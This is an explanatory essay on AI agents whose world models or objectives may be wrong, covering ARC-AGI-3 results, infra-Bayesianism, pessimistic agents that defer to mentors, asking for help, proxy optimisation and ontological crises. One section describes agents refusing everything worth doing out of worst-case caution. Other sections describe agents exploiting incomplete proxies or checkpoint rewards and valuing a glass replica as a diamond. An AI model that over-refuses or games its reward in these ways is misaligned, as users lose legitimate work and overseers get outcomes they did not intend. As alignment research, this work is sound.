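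The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a typical successful human. The ratio is squared, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and the first of five is worth only a fifteenth of the game. In March the best model scored 0.50%, about what an agent would get by finishing only the first level in four of the 55 test games, at human speed. The designers say humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

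The ARC Prize Foundation now tests models with two kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
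| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with the standard harness, at 81.2%, in the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, so models from more than one company have succeeded.

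ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the September model, developed a shorthand for each game in its notes. In one game with mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote "14+=(59,11)" to record which cell to select for the operation it called 14+, presumably lengthening the mechanism of colour 14. It could then write a plan as a short series of extensions and retractions. Opus 5 had already done something similar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

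In another setup, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for the guards' patrols. It wrote a fourth program to compare its predictions with what happened, so it was testing its model as well as extending it.

With the provider adapter and the same maximum reasoning effort, Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. (The 99.9% came from a lower effort setting.) The model's weights were the same, so the extra 36 points came from what it could carry over from one move to the next. Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13.

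Other systems make the process easier to inspect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a model first decide which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter. The model then writes the game's rules as a program and checks the program against everything it has seen so far. Their 99% score is self-reported and covers only the easier public games, and they kept the better of two scores when a first attempt went badly. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model that saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. This system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition without training on the test games.

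These systems did not need a list of the games' mechanisms, which is strong evidence against the third premise if "predefined" means that the designers listed the possibilities. Roli and colleagues might answer that everything in a digital environment is predefined, so it contains nothing new to discover. But the rules were predefined in the game's program, and Astra had to discover them.

This evidence has limits, though. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended rules and goals, unlike the real world. The grid can show only 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ different pictures, or about 10⁴⁹³², which is still a small world in Savage's sense. The designers also restricted the games to basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and agents, which language models already have words for. Some of the improvement since March may come from training on similar games, which the designers had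 warned that developers could generate. ARC Prize is now working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether systems can create genuinely new ideas.

### A world that stays bigger

Even an agent that is very good at inventing concepts can be too small to represent everything it needs. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this the *big world hypothesis*. They argue that in many problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it could not represent the best course of action for every situation even with unlimited data. Better computers will not necessarily close the gap, because the environment includes other agents whose computers also improve.

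They conclude that such an agent should keep learning instead of looking for a final model. Suppose a coin lands heads 100 times, then tails 100 times, and so on. Two agents assume that the chance of heads is constant. The first estimates this chance from all the tosses so far, and in the long run guesses correctly only about half the time. The second moves its estimate three-quarters of the way towards each new result. When a run of heads ends, its estimate drops from almost 1 to about 0.25, so it gets one toss wrong and the next 99 right.

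The second agent never discovers that the coin changes every 100 tosses. Its hypotheses are as wrong as the first agent's, but it replaces them quickly enough that their errors don't matter much. This works because the coin changes slowly. On the alternating coin, the same agent would get every toss wrong.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models an agent as part of one large computation. It proves that such an agent, however large, is in the same position as one that can only partly observe an environment with infinitely many states. The paper proposes judging an agent by its *interactivity*, roughly its ability to keep adapting its behaviour by learning new predictions. In its experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew. Nonlinear networks can express far more functions than linear ones, so a richer hypothesis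 class did not by itself keep the agent learning.

### Agents that model each other

Other agents are an especially difficult part of a large world, because they may be modelling the agent too. In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game learn to predict each other, and eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Beliefs that meet this condition are said to contain a *grain of truth*.

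This condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose an agent considers fifty kinds of opponent, each computing for 1,000 steps before every move. The agent needs 50,000 steps to simulate them all. An opponent built in the same way also needs 50,000 steps, so it is not among the fifty. If the agent adds this opponent to its list, it needs 100,000 steps. But an opponent that has made the same addition also needs 100,000 steps, so it is also missing from the list.

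Unlimited computing power does not end this regress. The hypothesis class of AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, contains every computable environment. But AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside that class.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a formal solution in 2016. Their agents can consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will probably do, even if that program consults the oracle too. Someone could try to defeat the oracle with a program that asks whether it is itself more likely than not to say "heads", and then does the opposite. Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then never say "heads". Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always say it.

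The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs "heads" with probability exactly one half. The true answer is then on the borderline between yes and no, where the rules allow the oracle to randomise. A fixed-point theorem, similar to the one used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

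Leike and colleagues used this oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents whose beliefs range over that class. The regress stops because an agent can ask the oracle about its opponent instead of simulating that opponent.

Having the truth in the class is not enough if the agents do not know what kind of environment they are in, because a Bayesian agent may begin with beliefs that discourage it from ever trying the actions that would correct them. Leike and colleagues therefore also studied *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts on it for a while. Agents that do this come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, even in an unknown environment, as long as it is computable. In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended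 the solution to a wider range of games and applied it to agents that predict their own actions.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. An algorithm can approximate one with answers that eventually stop changing, but it cannot determine when they have stopped. Reflective oracles therefore let an agent represent other agents in principle, but do not let it predict them in time to act. Two real agents cannot both simulate each other in full, because each would have to compute for longer than the other.

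## Choosing well when every model may be wrong

Agents that cannot hold an exact model of their world, or of each other, still have to act. An ordinary Bayesian agent acts as if one of its hypotheses were true, so it can become certain of a false one. If an agent accepts that all its hypotheses may be false, it needs another way to choose. It can use less specific hypotheses, prepare for the worst of its plausible models, or ask for help before it does anything irreversible.

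### Hypotheses that leave something open

A full hypothesis about a series of coin tosses gives a probability to every possible sequence. A partial hypothesis might specify only that every second toss is tails and leave the other tosses open. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions under which tosses 2, 4, 6 and so on are certain to be tails. One member describes a coin that alternates between heads and tails, and another describes a coin that always lands tails. In others, a pseudorandom generator determines the odd-numbered tosses.

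If the odd tosses come from such a generator, an agent with limited memory may have no full hypothesis that describes the coin correctly. But its partial hypothesis is still true, and is enough to win every bet on the even tosses.

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and choice with hypotheses of this kind. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), proposed it as a solution for agents whose hypothesis class does not contain the truth. For each policy π (a plan for what to do in every situation), the agent finds the lowest expected payoff under any distribution P in its set H. It then picks the policy for which this figure is highest:

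max over π of [min over P in H of E_P(payoff of π)].

Suppose somebody offers the agent 1.1 to 1 on heads. Before an even toss, the agent declines because the bet loses 1 under every distribution in the set. Before an odd toss, it declines because some distributions make heads impossible, so the lowest expected value is again −1. It also declines the same odds on tails before an odd toss, because some distributions make tails impossible. But if it can place both bets on the same odd toss, it accepts, because one bet wins 1.1 and the other loses 1, so the pair gains 0.10 however the coin lands.

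In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, the host asks what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy first answers that it is unclear how to define the average when there are infinitely many dimensions. The bets suggest a practical problem too. An even average over all the ways the odd tosses could fall treats each odd toss as a fair coin flip, so an opponent who knew the next toss could lead the agent into the same losing bets that the memoryless agent makes.

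An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold several partial hypotheses and give each a weight. The value of a policy is then the weighted sum of its worst cases, one from each hypothesis. The weights let the agent choose between policies even when it considers disasters it cannot influence. A hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything lowers the value of all policies equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead put the meteor in a single set with all the other possibilities, every policy would have the same worst case and the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

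### Keeping to a plan

Worst-case agents can contradict their own plans when they learn something. In a variant of a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent draws a ball without looking. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets $1. If not, the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow and can bet on red or blue to win $1.

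In advance, the plan to bet on blue is better. It pays out on any blue or yellow ball, so it is worth exactly 60/90 of a dollar, or about 67 cents. The plan to bet on red pays out on any red or yellow ball, and there might be only 30 of those among the 90. But once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, the worst case for blue is that the urn contains no blue balls, while red still wins at least a third of the time. An agent that discards the yellow balls therefore switches to red, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

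The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping the value of outcomes that could have happened but didn't. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a payoff f under that member is λ·E_μ(f) + b. When the agent observes an event, it restricts μ to that event and increases b by the expected payoff from the outcomes the event ruled out.

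If there are k blue balls, the offset is (60 − k)/90. Betting on blue is worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is 67 cents for every k. Betting on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which falls to 33 cents when k is 60. So the agent keeps to its plan and bets on blue.

### The trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues implemented the theory as a program and tested it on *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several arms and observes only that arm's reward. The program behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent when its set contained a single distribution.

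In one experiment, the first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change before every pull, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per pull than the better arm would give, while an agent that always pulls the first can average 0.5 less. However, the Bayesian agents in this comparison had put all their belief on one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

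In a second experiment, the agents could learn. They chose between two arms without knowing which was which. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the more often rewarding arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, and either always took the action with the highest expected reward ("greedy") or used Thompson sampling. The infra-Bayesian agent instead used the worst case over safe and risky worlds. Regret here is measured in expected reward, not log-loss.

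| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Initial belief in risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None needed | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
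| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None needed | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But in mostly safe worlds its median regret was 39.6, which was 99 times that of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so the agent typically pulled that arm 99 times in what appear from the figures to be runs of 100 pulls.

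The Bayesian also needed a very wrong prior to fail. The regrets imply that the trap goes off on 1% of pulls, so the better-paying arm is worth 0.7 − 10α to an agent that gives the risky world a probability of α. This is higher than the other arm's 0.3 only if α is below 4%. A Bayesian that started with α at 10% would probably have avoided the trap once it had worked out which arm was which.

Both kinds of agent could represent safe and risky worlds, so this experiment tested the effect of a bad prior rather than a missing hypothesis. The program also succeeded on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a second box behind. That didn't test a missing hypothesis either, because the agent knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. Nobody seems to have tested the program on a world that fits one of the agent's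 partial hypotheses but none of a Bayesian's full ones, which is where the theory should help most.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

An agent can be pessimistic with full hypotheses too. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that selects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy whose worst case among those models is best.

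Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. A new action is worth 0.9 in the first two, 0.1 in the third and nothing in the fourth, while a familiar action is worth 0.6 in all of them. The new action has the higher average value, about 0.82. With β = 0.85, the agent keeps only the first two models and chooses the new action. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the third, where the new action is worth only 0.1, so it chooses the familiar one.

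Such an agent rarely tries anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a *mentor*, a person or a trusted program that can choose an action for it. The agent estimates how well the mentor would do by drawing a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It lets the mentor choose if this estimate exceeds its worst-case estimate for itself by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case estimate is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it lets the mentor choose falls to zero.

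Their main safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let E be an event that has never happened. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause it is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is a constant that depends on E. The proof uses a copy of the true model in which all reward stops forever once E happens. Until then, the copy and the original make identical predictions, so no evidence can make the copy less likely relative to the original. If β is close enough to 1, the copy is always among the models the agent keeps. Causing E then has a worst case of zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

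Nobody has to describe E in advance or know that it is harmful. But the agent's model class must contain both the true model and the copy, which has to recognise E. The required pessimism can be extreme. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 99.99999%. The guarantee also does not restrict the mentor, who may cause E and so set a precedent.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, obtain a similar guarantee with a simpler agent. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it treats a reward of −L as possible and hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger this, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, to learn from it. It is competitive with its best mentor on all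 but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps.

This agent is never the first to trigger E if L is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent defer more. The expected number of steps on which it defers for safety is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the weight it gives to a reward one step later. For a 20-bit event, ignoring C and taking γ = 0.99 and w = 2^−100, this comes to about 7 billion steps. That is finite, so deferring eventually becomes rare, but "eventually" may be a long time.

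### Asking before an irreversible step

A third approach uses no model of the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces a new situation in every round and must either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is for the product of these chances over all T rounds to be nearly as high as the mentor's. This is much harder than making few mistakes on average, because even a 0.1% risk per round gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds.

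The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm mostly follows a policy it has learned from the mentor's answers. Before acting, it looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that situation is too far away, it asks. The agent can therefore make mistakes only near situations where the mentor took the same action, and those mistakes are not very dangerous. With one version of the assumptions,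 the expected gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's is at most of order

(dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T.

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of policies, n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation, L is how quickly risk can grow with distance, and σ is smaller when situations can cluster more tightly. The gap and the share of rounds in which the agent asks both fall to zero as T grows.

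*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some states have no way out. Without help, such an agent may have to guess between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. With a mentor, both its total regret and its number of questions grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors.

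By that formula, the share of steps with questions is about 3% for one dimension and a million steps. With ten dimensions it is 53%, and lowering it to 10% would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues call these bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve them considerably.

These results assume a lot about the mentor. The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks and must always follow the same policy. That policy must belong to a class the agent knows, so the results still assume realisability, but of the mentor's policy rather than the world. The mentor's advice must also carry over to similar situations. The mentor need not be optimal, but the agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor.

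Human helpers also get tired. *Learning to Trust* (2025) warns that unlimited questions can burden people and make their later advice worse, and proposes penalising the agent for each question and capping the total. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to predict when an operator's help would be useful, because badly timed interventions add to the operator's workload without improving the robot's performance. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues limit the number of questions, but assume that the answers don't get worse as the questions add up.

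### Worst cases that are not in the set

One objection to all these methods is that an agent can only prepare for the worst case it can express. Even the most pessimistic choice of volatility in Black 76, for example, would not have prepared a trader for negative oil prices.

An infra-Bayesian can reply that a hypothesis does not have to describe every world it allows. "The price will be between −$1,000 and $1,000" covers every pattern of prices in that range, including patterns too complicated for any agent to compute. But someone must already have included negative prices among the possible observations. Partial hypotheses therefore help much more with patterns missing from an agent's models than with outcomes missing from its set of possible observations.

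Cohen and Hutter can reply that their agent only needs to represent the trigger of a disaster, not the disaster itself. A farmer who has never thought of fungus can still avoid an infection that comes with an untried seed by not planting it. This doesn't protect him if the fungus attacks his usual crop, because planting that crop is nothing new to him. Cohen and Hutter also suggest using the class of all computable models, which much more plausibly includes the truth. This makes the agent intractable, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, which uses such a class, is not even computable.

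Plaut and colleagues' agent relies on the mentor for what it doesn't know. It needs no hypothesis about what might go wrong, only a measure of how unfamiliar its situation is. But that measure also depends on how the agent represents the situation. If an agent that knows cats has the same features for dogs, it won't ask the mentor for help when it meets its first dog. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

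Another reply is to build the set from measurements. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) approves a change of plan only if it is an improvement in every world in a set. For a task with a known, finite list of states, the method tries every action in every state n times and includes all worlds close enough to the results. The paper's formula implies that with 10 states, 50 combinations of state and action, and a 5% chance of missing the truth, about 3,000 trials of each combination are enough to estimate its outcome probabilities to within 0.05. This gives a reason to believe that the truth is in the set. But it requires a complete list of states and thousands of trials of every action, which is impossible if any action is irreversible.

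### What caution costs

An agent that plans for the worst case can refuse everything worth doing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor and can either act or abstain in each round. It earns and learns nothing when it abstains, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in a familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation.

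Suppose L is 10 and the agent faces 1,000 situations, all at a distance of 1,000. Acting might always earn 1, or it might always earn 1 − 10 × 1,000 = −9,999. The agent can't rule out either, so an agent that plans for the worst case abstains every time. If acting would in fact have earned 1, the agent gives up all 1,000 points it could have earned. Liaw and Plaut prove that when every situation is this unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret falls to zero.

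Even so, they also show that recklessness can be worse, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. When the situations come from a fixed distribution, their algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar case and stops wherever it has evidence of harm. Its average regret falls to zero, though slowly when situations have many dimensions.

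Whether refusal is the cautious choice depends on how the agent measures the worst case. If L = 1 in the same example, a single attempt leads to a regret of 999 in the bad world and, if rewards are not too noisy, shows which world the agent is in. Never acting leads to a regret of 1,000 in the good world. An agent that minimises its worst-case regret would try once, but one that maximises its worst-case reward would still refuse.

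Cohen and Hutter's agent ignores its least likely models because, in earlier experiments they cite, extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The benefit of pessimism also depends on the quality of the agent's model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues tested a small Llama model on tasks that involve calling software tools, and gave it a learned model that predicts the results of its actions. On one benchmark, it succeeded 69% of the time without the predictions, 23% when it always relied on them, and 42% when it used them pessimistically. On another, the corresponding figures were 65%, 67% and 94%.

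An agent that avoids anything its mentors have never done will also avoid good things that are new. A research system with this restriction might refuse to make a new drug for the same reason it refuses to make a new poison. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their agent may be unable to achieve a result that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

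## Goals that refer to things the agent does not represent

An agent's objective can have gaps, just like the beliefs, observations and actions available to it. For example, a recommendation system may predict very accurately which videos keep people watching but have an objective that leaves out their well-being. Searching harder doesn't change the approximation error from a gap in the model, but it can make the outcome worse when the gap is in the objective.

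### Leaving out something people value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective, the *proxy*, depends on only some of them. The attributes compete for resources, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. They prove that if the robot improves the proxy until the world settles at the proxy's maximum, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value.

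When the proxy is at its maximum, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could raise the proxy further by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below zero. The true value of a state is x + y, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of either attribute costs twice as much as the one before. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. It might take this route:

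| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser uses the unused part of the budget, and true value rises. After that, it can add happiness only by giving up beauty. Each unit of beauty it gives up adds less happiness than the one before, and the last adds 0.08 units.

The damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall. If beauty could drop to −10, the optimiser would finish with 4.32 units of happiness and a true value of −5.68. Happiness cannot exceed 4.32 on this budget, so a lower floor for beauty greatly reduces the true value while barely raising the proxy.

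Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value u, the set of states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u must be *compact*, which roughly means that nobody can keep moving in one direction without breaking the budget or falling below u. This condition holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true value down to any chosen level or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

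### When does a proxy do harm?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The example above satisfies it, but if the world starts with 2 units of each attribute, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value that has a lower limit. If the values in the table were squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, compactness would fail, even though the ranking of states would stay the same and the optimiser would do the same damage.

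Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds when the proxy omits some attribute that is currently above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. A world with 3 units of each attribute meets this condition, because the best feasible state without beauty is worth only 4.25, but a world with 2 units of each does not. Whenever the condition holds, fully maximising the proxy makes the world worse.

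This condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it supposes that losing the attribute entirely would be worse than the status quo. But it is much easier to check, at least for an attribute somebody has thought of. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether it would give up all significance in its papers to get as many as its staff could write.

Both analyses describe the state optimisation ends in, not how soon the harm begins. They also depend on the attributes competing for resources. If beauty used no resources, the optimiser would gain nothing by reducing it.

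One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes. In the example, it would stop at the second row of the table, with 6.58 out of a possible 6.64. However, a robot can only hold an attribute constant if something in the system tracks it, and the designers may not have thought of that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can reach the best state by regularly changing the proxy, so that it always covers the attributes that matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the robot holds the rest constant. Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure all these attributes. A less demanding rule is to stop when life seems to be getting worse, although harm may show up late, and a decline may have another cause.

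A proxy can do harm even if it omits nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit both to a goal and to a step on the way to it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so it averages 0.1 per step. If the designers also give it 0.2 per step for standing at the last checkpoint, it gets more reward by staying there forever.

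### Tasks that no reward can state

Sometimes the designers know everything that matters, but the form of the objective can't express it. In reinforcement learning, the objective is usually a *Markov reward function*, which rewards the agent based on its current state, its action and perhaps the next state, but not its earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no such function can express.

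Their smallest example has two states and two actions. Picture two rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2, and an agent that moves to the other room whichever button it presses. The task is to use each button in exactly one room. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the buttons in the left room, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards in the right. One visit to each room then earns:

- L₁ + R₂ or L₂ + R₁ under the two acceptable policies;
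- L₁ + R₁ or L₂ + R₂ under the two unacceptable ones.

Each pair adds up to L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Giving less weight to later rewards doesn't help, because it scales R₁ and R₂ equally.

A designer could set L₁ and R₂ to 1 and the other rewards to 0, which picks out one acceptable policy without expressing what makes it acceptable. The agent then presses 1 on the left and 2 on the right, as it should. But if button 1 in the left room breaks, the agent will press 2 in both rooms, which earns 1 per round, rather than follow the remaining acceptable policy, which earns nothing.

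This task can be expressed with a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks what has happened and bases the reward on its own state as well as the agent's. Here it needs only one bit of memory, as with the alternating coin, to store the last button pressed, and it gives a reward of 1 whenever the next button is different. After the first press, both acceptable policies receive 1 every time and the unacceptable ones receive nothing. Storing the last move would also handle another of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction. Rewards that depend on the whole history are more general, but they are hard to learn because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

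This kind of gap is easier to detect than a missing attribute. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that either finds a suitable Markov reward function or determines that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They tested it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting. But the algorithm needs a finite environment and an exact statement of the task, so it can't detect a requirement the designers forgot to state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) extends the analysis to three broader classes and gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a task. Modal tasks, such as always keeping a way back to the start, concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

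### When the goal's terms disappear

An agent's goal can stop being well defined when the agent replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains. In one example, an agent that believes in classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a better, quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so it has no way to evaluate its goal.

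Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people want changes in the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. Let φ be a map that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state is worth the average of U over the old states that φ assigns to it. To choose φ, the agent also needs a map ψ in the opposite direction, and it looks for the pair that best lets each model imitate the other:

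1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the result back with ψ and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same starting from the old model, and also compare what the two models predict the sensors will show.

The agent measures each mismatch by KL divergence and adjusts φ and ψ to make the total as small as possible.

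De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, then learns that it has five. The best maps De Blanc found matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old middle cells. The right-hand cell therefore kept a utility of 1 and the others stayed at 0, as one would hope. If the goal had been the third cell of four, the same map would have given the fourth cell of five a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, which is defensible but less obviously right.

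De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck on several inferior solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs.

A deeper weakness is that the method matches states by the observations they predict, which may not be why anyone valued them. Suppose an agent has to keep a diamond in a vault, and its old model has only the states "diamond" and "no diamond". Its new model adds a third, "glass replica", which looks the same as a diamond on camera and in every other way the agent can observe. The best map sends the replica to "diamond", because "no diamond" would predict an empty vault on camera. The replica therefore gets as much utility as a real diamond.

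Some concepts should translate more safely. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to be functions of another's, if both agents make the same predictions about what they observe. Roughly, the variable must explain why separate parts of the data are correlated, and the agent must be able to infer it even when one part is missing. The temperature of a gas is a good candidate, because a thermometer gives nearly the same reading anywhere in it. So a goal about temperature might still make sense after the agent adopts quantum physics. Whether a diamond is genuine does not meet the conditions if nothing in the data reveals it.

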